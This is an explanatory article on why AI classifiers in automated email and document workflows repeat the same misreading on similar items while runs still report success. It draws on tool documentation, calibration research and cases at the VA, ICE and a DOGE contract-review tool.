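# Repeated misreadings in AI-driven automations: why one error recurs on every similar item, and how it is caught

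## What is an automation with an AI model in it, and what counts as a misreading?

An automation is a chain of software steps that starts on its own when an item arrives, such as an email, a form, a scanned document or a case file. Automations are decades old, but for most of that time they could act only on things a program can test exactly, such as a sender's address or a ticked box. Large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to interpret and produce writing, changed that. Many organisations now put such a model in the middle of the chain, where it turns free text into something the later steps can use, and no person looks at each item as it passes through.

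The model gets some items wrong, and it tends to repeat its mistakes on similar items. If it misreads an unusual kind of message once, it will probably misread later messages of that kind in the same way. The surrounding software still records the work as normal.

### From incoming email to finished action

For example, a customer's email to an online shop can start a run of an automation. The first steps extract the text and pass it to the model step, where the AI model reads the item and returns a label, a value or a decision. A label is a category that determines what happens to the item next. A value might be the total on an invoice, and a decision might be "approve".

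n8n, a tool for building automations, offers a ready-made model step, and n8n's *Text Classifier* shows how little goes into one. The person who builds the automation chooses the text to classify and writes a list of categories, each with a name and a description of what it means. A written instruction with the list inside it goes to the model together with the text. The model picks a category, and the email continues down the branch of the automation that belongs to it. The builder can let the model pick several categories for one email. There is also a setting for emails that match none of them. Unless the builder changes it, the step drops such an email, and the alternative is a separate branch named "Other".

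The later steps are ordinary software, so they need the model's answer in a fixed format rather than free prose. Providers of AI models have largely solved this problem. OpenAI's Structured Outputs holds the reply to a format that the developer defines, so that no required field is missing and the label always comes from the permitted list, unless the model refuses on safety grounds or the reply hits a length limit and breaks off. n8n's classifier has an optional repair function that sends the error back to the model and asks for a corrected version when a reply doesn't fit the format.

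Both features concern only the form of the answer. If the list holds five labels and the model picks the wrong one, the answer still fits the format and there is nothing to repair. A strict format may even make a misreading harder to notice. A model free to choose its own words might have answered "duplicate order", which is not on the list, and the run would have crashed where someone could see it. When the model has to choose from the list, the next step accepts its answer even if it is wrong.

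Depending on the label, the next step sends a reply, pays a refund, files or deletes the message, or changes the customer's record.

### A current product: email classification in Dynamics 365

Dynamics 365 Customer Service is Microsoft's software for customer-support teams. Support representatives use it to track each customer problem in a record called a case. Microsoft says the system previously created a case for every email sent to a monitored mailbox, started the clock on the promised response time and assigned a representative. With email classification, generally available since June 2026, an AI model first labels each email, and the label can determine whether the system creates a case.

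An administrator sets this up by naming and describing the categories (Microsoft's examples include Billing, Technical Support and Marketing), choosing which incoming emails the model should evaluate, and turning the feature on. Before turning it on, the company can use a simulation mode to test the categories on its own past emails. This is useful, but it can't test kinds of email the company hasn't received yet.

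The label then goes to an older part of the product, the rules for automatic record creation. As Microsoft's *Automatically create or update records* explains, the administrator writes a list of conditions, and the software checks them in order. When an email meets a condition, the software creates a case and ignores the rest. The rule can also send the customer a reply from a template. With classification in place, the category becomes one of the conditions, so a company can keep emails under Marketing or Notifications from becoming cases.

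This is clearly the right outcome for most of those emails. An earlier notice, Microsoft's *Automate case lifecycle tasks with Case Management Agent* (2025), gave "thank you" emails and marketing spam as examples of messages that need no case. But suppose a customer writes "Thank you for the quick delivery, though the second box was empty", and the model files it with the thank-yous. Under a rule that creates no case for thank-yous, no response clock starts and no representative gets the problem. A person can still correct the label by hand, according to Microsoft's *Classify emails in predefined taxonomy (categories and subcategories)* (2026), a notice about an August 2026 extension of the feature. But they would first have to come across the email, and the feature is meant to keep such emails out of the queue.

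Other steps can do more with a reading, such as replying to a customer. Microsoft's *Resolve customer emails autonomously with AI* (2026) announced a function, due for general release on 30 September 2026, that handles a customer's email from start to finish. It works out what the customer wants, checks whether it has the information and permitted actions to deal with the request, and answers. By default it creates a case only if the customer is dissatisfied or the problem remains. Administrators can choose a more cautious level for each line of business. At the most cautious level, the system only drafts a reply, which a representative reviews and sends. At the most automatic level, the customer is likely to be the first person to see a misreading.

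### Technical errors and misreadings

A technical error is a failure in the automation itself that stops the run, for example when the server hosting the model doesn't answer in time or a required field arrives empty. A misreading is a well-formed output of the model step that is wrong about what the item says or asks, and the run continues to the end.

The documentation of the common automation tools reflects this distinction. Zapier, which connects thousands of business applications, gives every run a status, and its *Review run statuses in Zaps* defines each one. "Errored" means that the run hit a problem and did not succeed. The example is a step that posts a message to the chat program Slack but receives no message text. "Successful" means that every step ran without issues. "Filtered" means that the item failed to meet a condition the builder had set, so the remaining steps did not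 run. Zapier doesn't count this as an error. By default, Zapier emails the account holder about each error as it occurs.

When one program sends a request to another, the reply carries a numeric code for success or failure, and Zapier uses that code to determine whether an error has occurred. Its guidance to developers warns against returning the success code 200 when a request has failed, even if the accompanying text describes the failure, because the run history will then show no error. A wrong label from a model also arrives with a success code, but with no accompanying text describing the mistake.

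| What happens to the email | Status of the run in Zapier | Error email by default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A later step needs a field and receives a blank | Errored | Yes |
| The email fails a filter condition | Filtered | No |
| The model returns the right label and every step completes | Successful | No |
| The model returns the wrong label and every step completes | Successful | No |

The last two rows are identical, and that is the whole difficulty.

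A technical error does not always reach a person either. If the builder has added an error handler, an alternative path for failed runs, Zapier sends no error email when that path runs. n8n leaves the alert to the builder. As n8n's *Handle errors gracefully* explains, the builder can create a second automation, an error workflow, and link it to the first so that it sends an email or Slack message whenever the first one fails. Microsoft's Power Automate has ready-made alerts for automations whose success rate falls too low, but in the version that Microsoft's *Create alerts for your resources (preview)* covers, they appear only on an administrator's page, and the administrator has to write a custom alert to get an email. Still, in all three tools somebody can find a technical error by looking for failed runs. A misreading does not show up as a failed run, which makes it a common source of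 silent failure, a failure that sends no usable warning to any person.

n8n does let a builder make a run fail on purpose, with a step called Stop And Error that triggers the error workflow under conditions of the builder's choosing. This might look like a remedy for misreadings. For some faults it works well: a condition such as "the label is missing" is easy to write. "The label is wrong" is another matter, since a program can test it only if it has some other source for the right answer, and the automation contains just one reading of the email.

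A few borderline cases clarify what counts as a misreading. If the model labels an email correctly and the company's rule for that label is a bad one, the customer suffers, but the model has misread nothing. If two experienced employees would disagree about an email even with the category descriptions in front of them, it is hard to call either label a misreading. When n8n's classifier drops an email because it finds no matching category, the model has misread the email if it clearly belonged in one of the categories. If the email fitted none of them, the fault lies with whoever wrote the categories and left the default setting in place.

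### A worked example: the second order

Suppose an online shop receives 500 emails a day. A model step sorts them under five labels: order change, delivery, billing, account cancellation and general enquiry. On an ordinary day, 30 emails ask to close an account, and the remaining 470 fall under the other four labels. When the model labels an email as account cancellation, the automation closes the customer's account and sends a confirmation. For simplicity, assume the model labels all these ordinary emails correctly.

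Then a fault on the shop's website starts to produce duplicate orders. Customers who bought one kettle find two on their statement, and ten of them a day write some version of "please cancel the second one". These emails belong under order change. The model step files all ten as account cancellations. (The daily total stays at 500, on the assumption that ten fewer emails of other kinds arrive.)

The account cancellation label now receives 40 emails a day in place of 30. Three different figures describe the model's performance, and all of them are correct:

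- Over all emails, the model is right 490 times out of 500, an accuracy of 98%.
- Among emails under account cancellation, it is right 30 times out of 40, so a quarter of that label is wrong.
- Among emails about duplicate orders, it is right 0 times out of 10.

A manager who sees only the first figure has little reason to worry. But the shop closes an account that each of the ten customers wanted to keep, and still sends them the second kettle. After a week, this has happened to 70 customers.

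All 500 daily runs complete, so Zapier would mark every one "Successful". If the ten emails had crashed the automation instead, Zapier would by default have sent ten error emails on the first day. Power Automate's ready-made alert covers automations with at least 150 runs a day and triggers when the success rate falls below 90%. Ten crashes in 500 runs would leave the rate at 98%, and it would take more than 50 a day to trigger the alert. But the ten runs would still have appeared as failures in the list of runs.

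### Fixed rules can repeat an error too

In some of the best-documented cases of repeated error, the software extracts data from scanned documents and applies fixed rules that people wrote in advance, rather than using a language model to read and judge them. The Veterans Benefits Administration, the part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) that pays benefits, has used such a system since May 2020 to automate decisions on monthly payments to the survivors of veterans who died because of their service. The system takes data from documents such as death certificates and application forms. If a claim meets all the rules, the system can grant it, authorise the payment and write the notification letter with no person involved. Claims that it cannot grant go to staff.

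The department's internal watchdog, the VA Office of Inspector General, examined an estimated 8,100 of these automated decisions from September 2023 through August 2024 in its *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026). The evidence supported granting the benefit in most cases, but at least 8,000 decisions had at least one legal or procedural deficiency in the decision or the letter, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence. Errors in at least 2% of the decisions led to improper payments totaling at least $2.7 million. Some of those grants lacked medical evidence linking the death to a service-connected disability.

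Many of these deficiencies are not misreadings in the sense above. A letter that leaves out a legally required finding is flawed in its composition, regardless of how the system read the death certificate. But errors repeat the same way in both kinds of automation. In a shared error, every item of a certain kind passes through one flawed step and comes out wrong for the same reason. The inspectors drew that conclusion about the fixed rules, warning that defects "will continue to recur" as long as any step or rule is deficient. When they looked at 20 more decisions from September and October 2025, they found similar errors.

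## Why does a model misread an unusual email?

A language model has no list of rules that somebody could read through to find the cause of an error, as they could with a program that follows fixed rules. Researchers can instead change one thing at a time, such as the name of a label, and see whether the model's answers change. Much of the newest research of this kind uses typed decision models, which take a document, a question and a list of possible answers, and return a probability for each answer rather than writing text. The first, Jev, from the company TypeSafe, appeared in September 2026 and does the same kind of sorting as the online shop's model step.

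Sometimes a model misreads an email simply because part of the text never reached it, as with a contract-reading tool that received only the first pages. The causes below can apply even when the model receives the whole email.

### The list has no place for the email

A model that must answer from a fixed list will choose an option even if none of them is right. *Beveridge* (2026) presents a set of typed decision models designed so that every answer must be one of the offered options.

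Suppose the shop had forgotten to put "order change" on its list. Customers who had ordered two kettles would still write "please cancel the second one", and the model would have to choose between "delivery", "billing", "account cancellation" and "general enquiry". A new employee would probably pick "general enquiry" or ask a colleague. The model may well pick "account cancellation", because it is the only label that mentions cancelling.

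In the running example, though, order change is on the list, and the model still gets all ten emails wrong.

### One word outweighs the rest of the email

The word "cancel" most likely causes the misreading. It appears in the customer's email and, as "cancellation", in the label "account cancellation", but not in "order change", which is what the customer is asking for.

A company can state its own rule in the description that accompanies each label's name. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) measured how much the name and the description each contribute in four small typed decision models and several ordinary language models. Deleting every description made almost no difference to one of the typed models, which was right about 85% of the time on standard classification tasks either way.

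The researchers then generated artificial support tickets with options named "escalate" and "hold", where only the options' descriptions contained the rule. Replacing these meaningful names with A and B raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. The names didn't affect VON, one of the four typed models, because its software never passed them to the model. When the researchers passed the names to VON, its accuracy fell from 85% to 23% on tests in which names and descriptions contradicted each other.

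The shop could carefully describe account cancellation as "the customer wants to close their account", and the model might still rely on the category's name. It is less clear how far this applies to the largest models, since the biggest one tested had about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. A company can check its own model without knowing any right answers. Azizi and colleagues suggest asking the same question twice, changing only the category names. If the model's probabilities for the categories change, the names are influencing its decision.

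Faraz, a developer, describes the same problem in *The Email Responder That Replied Unsubscribe to the CEO*, an anecdote that nobody has confirmed. Faraz built an automation for a sales team that received more than 200 emails a day, and it worked on 30 test emails. Then the company's chief executive asked a colleague to "unsubscribe" some details from an email thread and send a summary. The automation replied that the chief executive would get no more emails from the company, deleted the chief executive from the customer database and marked their address as do-not-contact. It also removed a sales representative who had asked to unsubscribe a potential customer from a series of messages.

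### The word "officer" in ICE applications

A more serious case occurred at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which had to hire 10,000 officers by the end of 2025. Recruits who were already law enforcement officers needed only four weeks of online training. Everyone else had to take an eight-week, in-person course at a federal academy in Georgia that covered immigration law and gun handling and included fitness tests. ICE used an AI tool to scan résumés for the experienced recruits.

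ICE's résumé-screening tool flagged anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer", according to NBC News' *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices without proper training* (2026). That included people who had worked as compliance officers or wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers. The tool placed most new applicants in the experienced group, though many had never worked for a police force, and many recruits went to field offices without proper training. ICE found the error in mid-autumn 2025, more than a month into the hiring surge. It began reviewing résumés by hand and called misplaced recruits back to the academy.

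This account comes from two unnamed law enforcement officials. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* repeats their story without adding a source. *ICE AI Resume Screening Error Allegedly Routed Inexperienced Recruits Into Inadequate Training Pathways* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database's public collection of reports about AI failures, lists the technology as unknown, so the tool may have been a language model or something closer to a keyword search. The officials also said that field offices train new officers further before sending them out, and that the affected recruits had most likely received it.

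Nobody has independently established how many people were affected, and the officials couldn't give a number. The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie's Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing Tech Error* reported that the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, acknowledged a technological "snag" but said it affected 200 of 12,000 hires. The department also said that nobody had gone on enforcement duty without appropriate training.

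Even the department's figures look worse when the errors are compared with the number of inexperienced hires. The department expected experienced officers to make up more than 85% of its 12,000 new hires. If that is right, fewer than 1,800 lacked experience, and the tool misplaced 200 of them. That is under 2% of all hires but at least one in nine of the people the longer course was meant for. The shop's figures show the same pattern, with 98% accuracy overall but none of the duplicate-order emails read correctly.

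### The instruction leaves a label undefined

Employees often know things about a label that nobody has written down. The shop's description of account cancellation might say only "customer wants to cancel". Staff would have been told in their first week that this means accounts, and that cancelled kettle orders go under order change, but the model is given only the description.

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, found this problem often. They took 24 published research papers, most of which had trained a special-purpose model on examples labelled by people, and replaced that model with Jev. Jev received a written question and the papers' own label definitions, but no training. It fell short of the original method on 34 of 46 test sets. In 18 of the 34, the researchers judged the main cause to be a convention that the label's name does not state. In one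 collection of hateful posts, for example, the people doing the labelling had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups. Jev took the name literally and applied it to 85 posts, against 150 in the human labelling. (An AI model drafted these judgments about causes and one of the researchers checked them, so 18 is a rough count.)

Writing the convention down can help modestly. When Šuppa and Kopčan added the missing conventions to the questions, scores rose by 2.5 points. An automated search for better questions, which used several hundred labelled examples, raised scores by 14.4 points on the same scale. A clearer definition is worth writing, but the shop shouldn't assume that the model will follow it.

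### The world has changed since someone wrote the instruction

Before the fault on the shop's website, a short email with "cancel" in it nearly always came from someone who wanted to close an account, so a test of that reading on past emails would have found no errors. After the fault, customers who wanted something else began to use the same words.

Neither the model nor the instruction has changed in this case, so the cause can't be an update or an edit. New products, a postal strike or a change in the law could have the same effect. Research on typed decision models offers little help here so far, because the models are so new. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of the early evidence, lists as an open problem whether their confidence stays meaningful when the workload changes. All the studies of Jev that it covers come from essentially the same few weeks.

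### Does the model's confidence warn of the error?

Many systems attach a confidence score to each label, meant to estimate how likely the label is to be right. If the scores for the ten duplicate-order emails were low, the automation could hold those emails for a person to check.

The usual standard for such scores is calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Suppose the model gives each of the shop's 500 emails that day a confidence of 98%, and gets 490 of them, or 98%, right. It is perfectly calibrated, but it was also 98% confident about each of the ten emails it got wrong. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) points out that calibration is a property of groups of predictions and guarantees nothing about an individual answer. An unusual kind of email can be so rare that it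 barely affects the average.

Most models don't meet even this standard without correction. Research since 2022 has consistently found language models overconfident when asked to state their confidence, according to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026). Typed decision models can have the same problem. The one in *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) had an average confidence of 86.5% on multiple-choice questions but was right 67.8% of the time. Its developers then used a set of questions with known answers to scale the scores down, which brought average confidence to 69.8%, close to its accuracy. Scaling all the scores down together doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

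This works only if wrong answers get lower scores than right ones. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) tested several ways of getting a confidence score from a language model in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. They used four classification tasks, including judging whether a sentence is positive or negative and sorting questions by topic. The simplest way is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100. Another is to use the probability the model assigned to the label when producing it, though some commercial services don't reveal this. A third is to run the same item several times and count how often the answers agree.

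One measure in the study is how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance would give 50%. For the language model Qwen3-32B, the result was 66% when the score was a number the model was asked to give, 62% when it was the label's probability, and 57% when it was agreement over four runs. All three beat chance, but none comes close to separating right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-32B dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

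The shop's ten emails are probably a harder case than these averages suggest. Azizi and colleagues examined confidence on questions where a label's name and its description pointed to different answers, and found that wrong answers tended to have higher confidence scores than right ones. This makes sense if the model is choosing by the label's name. An email that says "cancel" closely matches a label that says "cancellation", and that match leads the model to both the wrong label and a high score.

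### Would an "unsure" label help?

The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "unsure" or "none of these" and send any email the model puts there to a person. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) tested such an option on short requests from a public dataset with 150 categories. For each request, a search program shortlisted ten categories, and the model could choose one of them or "none". The test included 100 requests that belonged to none of the 150 categories. It compared Jev, Laya (a typed decision model that anyone can download) and Qwen2.5-7B, a small ordinary language model.

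The table's last two columns apply the results to the version of the shop that forgot to list "order change", which receives 490 ordinary emails a day and 70 duplicate-order emails a week.

| Model | Requests outside the list caught | Ordinary requests wrongly rejected | Ordinary emails sent to staff per day | Duplicate-order emails missed per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laya | 99% | 48.8% | 239 | 1 |
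| Jev | 75% | 3.1% | 15 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 2.4% | 12 | 26 |

With Laya, staff would read nearly half the inbox. Jev seems worthwhile, since 15 extra emails a day is not much work, but 18 customers a week could still lose their accounts. These projections are probably optimistic, because most of the test requests would not have contained a word that matched a wrong label so closely. Results also vary a lot between systems. In *Narrow Decision Models*, the model chose "none of these" only 25% of the time when that was the right answer.

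In the original example, an "unsure" label would probably help less. "None of these" would also be wrong, because the correct label, order change, is on the list. "Unsure" would be reasonable, but the model would choose it only if the email seemed ambiguous, and "please cancel the second one" may look like a clear request to cancel an account.

### Sending low-confidence emails to a person

A confidence threshold works with the labels the shop already has. The automation acts on an answer if the model's confidence score is above, say, 90%, and otherwise passes the email to an employee.

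This can improve accuracy considerably, but it can also leave many items for people to handle. Šuppa and Kopčan tried it on six test sets where Jev was less accurate than the original method. On three of them, Jev matched the original method in most trials when it answered only the items it was confident about, which were 41% to 87% of the total. At those rates, people at the shop would read 65 to 295 emails a day. On the other three, which involved matching text to a list of 737 hacking techniques, they found no confidence threshold that worked.

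Scores that a model states in words also limit where a threshold can be set, because a threshold can't divide answers that share the same score. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on one of their datasets, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. One threshold sent 23.6% of the items to a person and gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Getting past 98% required the next available threshold, which sent 39.7%. The researchers avoided this by combining the stated number with the probabilities of its digits, which reached 98% with 28.1% sent to a person.

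A threshold chosen for one task may also fail on another. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* set thresholds for rejecting an item as "none" on one task and reused them on others. A threshold set for Jev on encyclopedia entries rejected 69.3% of the texts in an emotion-sorting task, even though the right label was available. One set on the emotion task never rejected anything. In one of these cases, setting a new threshold with 80 labelled pairs of test questions from the task at hand restored reasonable results, so the shop should set its threshold on its own emails rather than use a supplier's default. It would also have to recheck the threshold over time. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which simulated changing conditions, recommends doing so in every period when the change makes the model less accurate.

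All of this helps with emails when the model's score is low. But if the ten duplicate-order emails score 98%, a 90% threshold lets them all through, so people also need to check some of the confident answers.

### Adding examples of rare cases

The shop can also put examples in the instruction, such as "Please cancel the second one, I only wanted one kettle", labelled as an order change. Examples generally make language models more accurate, and one this close to the problem would probably prevent most of the ten misreadings. The model might still misread a differently worded email, such as "I seem to have two of everything, please cancel".

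Examples have a less predictable effect on confidence. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) found that adding examples to the instruction usually raised accuracy, but the gap between confidence and accuracy changed erratically and sometimes grew. A shop that adds examples should therefore check its threshold again. The researchers also built a small add-on model that corrects the confidence scores using the main model's performance on the examples. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the average gap from 12.2 to 4.5 percentage points. They did not test rare kinds of items separately, so the improvement may not extend to the duplicate-order emails.

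Faraz's repair of the "unsubscribe" automation shows how much the wording of an instruction can matter. Faraz first told the model to act only on direct requests, which failed because "unsubscribe the details from this thread" is a direct request. The second version made the model check that the sender was asking about their own subscription, that the subscription was to a mailing list, and that the emails came from the company. Anything else went to another label or to a person. Faraz reports that false removals fell to almost zero on a week of past emails. But Faraz could write those conditions only because the model had already misread the chief executive's email. Similarly, the shop can't add an example about duplicate orders until somebody has noticed one.

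## Why does one misreading repeat on every similar item?

The shop's model step closes ten accounts by mistake on Monday and ten more on Tuesday. In an ordinary automation, complaints and questions about Monday's closures don't reach the model. A new employee could easily make the same mistake on Monday, but by Tuesday an angry customer might have phoned, or a colleague might have asked why so many people were leaving.

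Each run sends the model the same written instruction with one new email. The model's parameters stay the same until someone replaces it with another version, and nothing carries over from one run to the next. If a representative reopens a wrongly closed account, that repairs one customer's record, but it doesn't affect later runs unless someone has built a way to feed the correction back.

Similar emails tend to get similar labels because the model, in effect, calculates each label from the text. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, compare the model to logistic regression, a standard statistical method that predicts an outcome from a few features of a case. A language model computes thousands of features from the text and uses them to assign a probability to each possible next word, or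 here to each label. "Please cancel the second one" and "I only need one, cancel the other" share most of those features, so the same label will usually be the most probable for both.

### Does a model give the same answer twice?

An AI model usually repeats a misreading, but less reliably than ordinary software repeats an error. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent 70 requests to seven commercial models, each through two online services. Every request asked whether public documents about a blood glucose meter met a requirement, and the model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine". Suzuki repeated each request five times on each of two days.

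The chance that two runs on the same day gave different labels ranged from 0% to 13.7%, depending on the model and the service. For GPT-6 Astra it was 5% to 8%. Twelve of the 14 combinations of model and service changed at least one label over the two days. Many of these requests contained very long documents, so labels for a two-line email probably vary less.

Many developers try to remove the variation by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero. Eight of the 14 combinations rejected that setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted it and still changed its label on 4 of the 70 requests through one of its two services. Part of the cause is that the provider's computers process many customers' requests together. The grouping slightly affects how the arithmetic rounds, and a tiny difference can occasionally change the label. When Suzuki ran an open model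 with software that prevents this, all 700 outputs were identical to the last character.

A provider can also change a model without telling its customers, as Fang and colleagues warn. The automation might then start reading the shop's ten emails correctly, or start misreading another kind, even though nobody at the shop has changed anything.

### Random and systematic error

Suzuki measured whether answers repeat, right or wrong, but the shop needs to know whether the wrong ones do. A random error changes from one attempt to the next, like a typing mistake. A systematic error has a lasting cause and comes out the same way each time, like the error of a kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too high. Weighing the flour ten times and taking the average reduces the random error, but the result is still 20 grams too high.

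Researchers sometimes treat agreement between runs as a sign of quality, but it doesn't rule out a systematic error, which would recur in every run. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), GPT-4 and GPT-4o labeled examples of distorted thinking five times. In GPT-4's most consistent setting, more than 90% of the texts had at least one label that appeared in all five runs. The paper reasonably concludes that such labels are less likely to be random.

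A model can label the same item consistently and still be wrong. In *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis*, Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026) gave 428 software problem reports to six models under three versions of the instruction, and ran every combination three times. The models had to decide whether each report described a fault in the program itself, a fault caused by something outside it, or no fault at all. All three runs gave the same label 89.5% of the time on average, yet 24.3% of the majority labels were wrong. Because the runs disagreed only 10.5% of the time, more than half of the wrong labels must have been unanimous.

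The models did worst on faults with an outside cause, mislabelling 50.6% of them, mostly as no fault at all. The three runs agreed on 80.1% of these reports, so at least 30% of them must have got the same wrong label every time.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.4 screened 1,131 research records for a literature review twice, under the same conditions. Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, the first run missed 55. The second run missed 40 of those 55 (73%), but only 14 of the 261 that the first run had kept (5%). Running the model again corrected some of its omissions but repeated most of them.

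In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, the closest match to the shop's problem, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested what happens when a document gives a familiar word a special meaning but the model isn't shown the definition. For one set of 761 questions, they invented the vocabulary of a trading desk and a restaurant group. The model DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of these questions wrong. Wu and Xiao then asked it each question ten more times, at a higher temperature so that its answers could vary more. On 93 of the 229 (41%), the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times.

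Taking the most common of the ten answers still left 142 of the 229 errors in place. It left 65% of the errors on familiar words with a new meaning, compared with 43% on words that kept their usual meaning. The model also got more questions wrong before the vote when familiar words had a new meaning, at 44% compared with 15% for words in their usual sense.

An error like this is partly random and partly systematic, and the systematic part is larger where a familiar word misleads the model, as "cancel" does in the shop's inbox. The shop could have the model label every email three times and take the majority label, but it would pay three times as much and most of the ten misreadings would probably remain.

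Fang and colleagues point out that systematic errors also distort any statistics a company draws from the labels, even when accuracy is high. The shop counts 40 account cancellations a day when only 30 customers want to leave. A manager reading the monthly chart sees a third more departures than there are, and may start offering discounts to stop them. If the ten errors were scattered at random over all five labels, they would partly offset each other.

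### How much difference does a shared error make?

All these studies gave a model the same text more than once. The shop's customers each write a different email, so the relevant measure is the correlation between the model's errors on different emails of the same kind, written ρ (the Greek letter rho). If ρ is 0, knowing that the model misread one email doesn't help predict whether it misread the others. If ρ is 1, the model gets all of them right or all of them wrong.

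Suppose 200 emails about duplicate orders arrive over 20 days. Call the number of emails n, and let p be the chance that the reader, whether a person or a model, gets any one of them wrong. Let p be 2%. The expected number of errors is n times p, which is 4, regardless of the correlation. What changes is how far the actual number is likely to fall from 4. Its variance is:

**variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]**

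The formula comes from counting each email as 1 if the reader gets it wrong and 0 if not. A single email has a variance of p(1 − p), so n emails contribute np(1 − p). Because emails can also go wrong together, each pair adds ρp(1 − p), and there are n(n − 1) pairs if each order counts separately. Adding both parts gives the formula. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the variance.

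In the first case, employees read the emails and make errors independently, so ρ is 0, the bracket equals 1, and the variance is 200 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.92, which gives a standard deviation of about 2. The staff would make between one and eight errors 96% of the time, and the chance of more than ten is about 1 in 400.

If one model reads all 200 emails in the same way, ρ is 1. The bracket then equals 200, the variance is 784 and the standard deviation is 28. The expected number of errors is still 4, but the actual number will be either 0, with a 98% chance, or 200, with a 2% chance.

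The 2% chance describes what the shop knows before it has seen any answers, even though the model will misread either all of these emails or none. Suppose the shop's customers send 50 unusual kinds of email, 200 of each, and the model misreads every email of one kind, but nobody knows which. That makes 200 errors in 10,000 emails, all affecting the same group of customers. Staff who made independent slips at a rate of 2% would also make about 200 errors, but these would be spread across all 50 kinds, with around four on each.

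Some cases fall in between. Suppose ten employees each handle 20 of the duplicate-order emails, and each has a 2% chance of misunderstanding what such emails ask for. An employee who misunderstands gets all 20 wrong.

| Who reads the 200 emails | ρ | Expected errors | Standard deviation | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff who make independent slips | 0 | 4 | 2 | Nearly always a few errors |
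| Ten employees, each consistent in their own reading | 0.1 | 4 | 9 | No errors (82% of the time), or 20 or more |
| One model that reads them all alike | 1 | 4 | 28 | No errors (98% of the time), or 200 |

For real models, the correlation falls somewhere between 0 and 1. The error rates that Gupta and colleagues report for their three types of report (51%, 12% and 17%) imply a correlation of roughly 0.13 between errors on reports of the same type. Even this small correlation would raise the standard deviation for the shop's 200 emails from 2 to about 10. Those three types are very broad. Emails that all say "please cancel the second one" have much more in common, so errors on them should be more strongly correlated.

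People who test AI models face the same problem, because tests often contain several questions about one passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to account for this when calculating the margin of error on a model's score. If the results within a group of questions are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as a single observation. By that logic, 200 duplicate-order emails that the model reads the same way also count as one observation.

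### When staff make the same mistake

People can also share the same error, so a comparison that assumes their errors are always independent makes them look better than they are. Suppose the shop's staff manual puts any email asking to cancel something under account cancellation. Everyone who follows it will close the wrong accounts, and ρ among the staff will also be close to 1. A reply template that everybody copies, or one experienced colleague whom everybody asks, can have the same effect.

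Even then, employees probably wouldn't make the error on every email, because they skim the manual, forget parts of it or decide that it can't mean what it says. Fang and colleagues list inconsistency between people as a drawback of labelling texts by hand, but here it would keep some accounts open. An employee who has closed five accounts and then has to apologise to the first customer also has a reason to stop before closing a sixth. The model's small inconsistencies can keep a few accounts open too, but a complaint won't change how it reads the next email.

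Speed also matters. At ten emails a day, the shop has 20 days to notice the problem, but an automation working through a backlog can make all 200 errors before the first customer complains.

### The contract tool that kept finding $34 million

Automated benefit decisions at the Department of Veterans Affairs repeated errors under fixed rules, and a language model used there also repeated an error on a large scale. In early 2025 President Trump ordered government agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The department says it has 76,000 contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group then run by Elon Musk, assigned Sahil Lavingia to help, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government. He started on 17 March and finished the first version of an AI tool on his second day, using AI to write some of the code.

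A source gave the investigative news organisation ProPublica the tool's code and the contracts it had flagged. ProPublica showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and government purchasing, who all said the tool was flawed.

The tool ran a language model from OpenAI on each contract twice. The first pass extracted basic facts such as the contract number and total value. The second decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the department could do without. Both passes used only the first 10,000 characters of the document, about 2,500 words, which held little more than summary information. Newer OpenAI models could process more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the department was already paying for.

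The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each. Some were worth as little as $35,000, so it overstated their value almost a thousandfold. Together, the 1,100 entries would add up to about $37 billion. Careless clerks might also get 1,100 values wrong, but they would be very unlikely to all write down the same number.

A separate ProPublica analysis of the tool's instructions gives two reasons for wrong values. Sometimes the tool received an outdated version of a contract with a much larger amount in it, and sometimes the model picked an irrelevant number from the page. It is unclear which produced the $34 million. The correct values were already in a public database.

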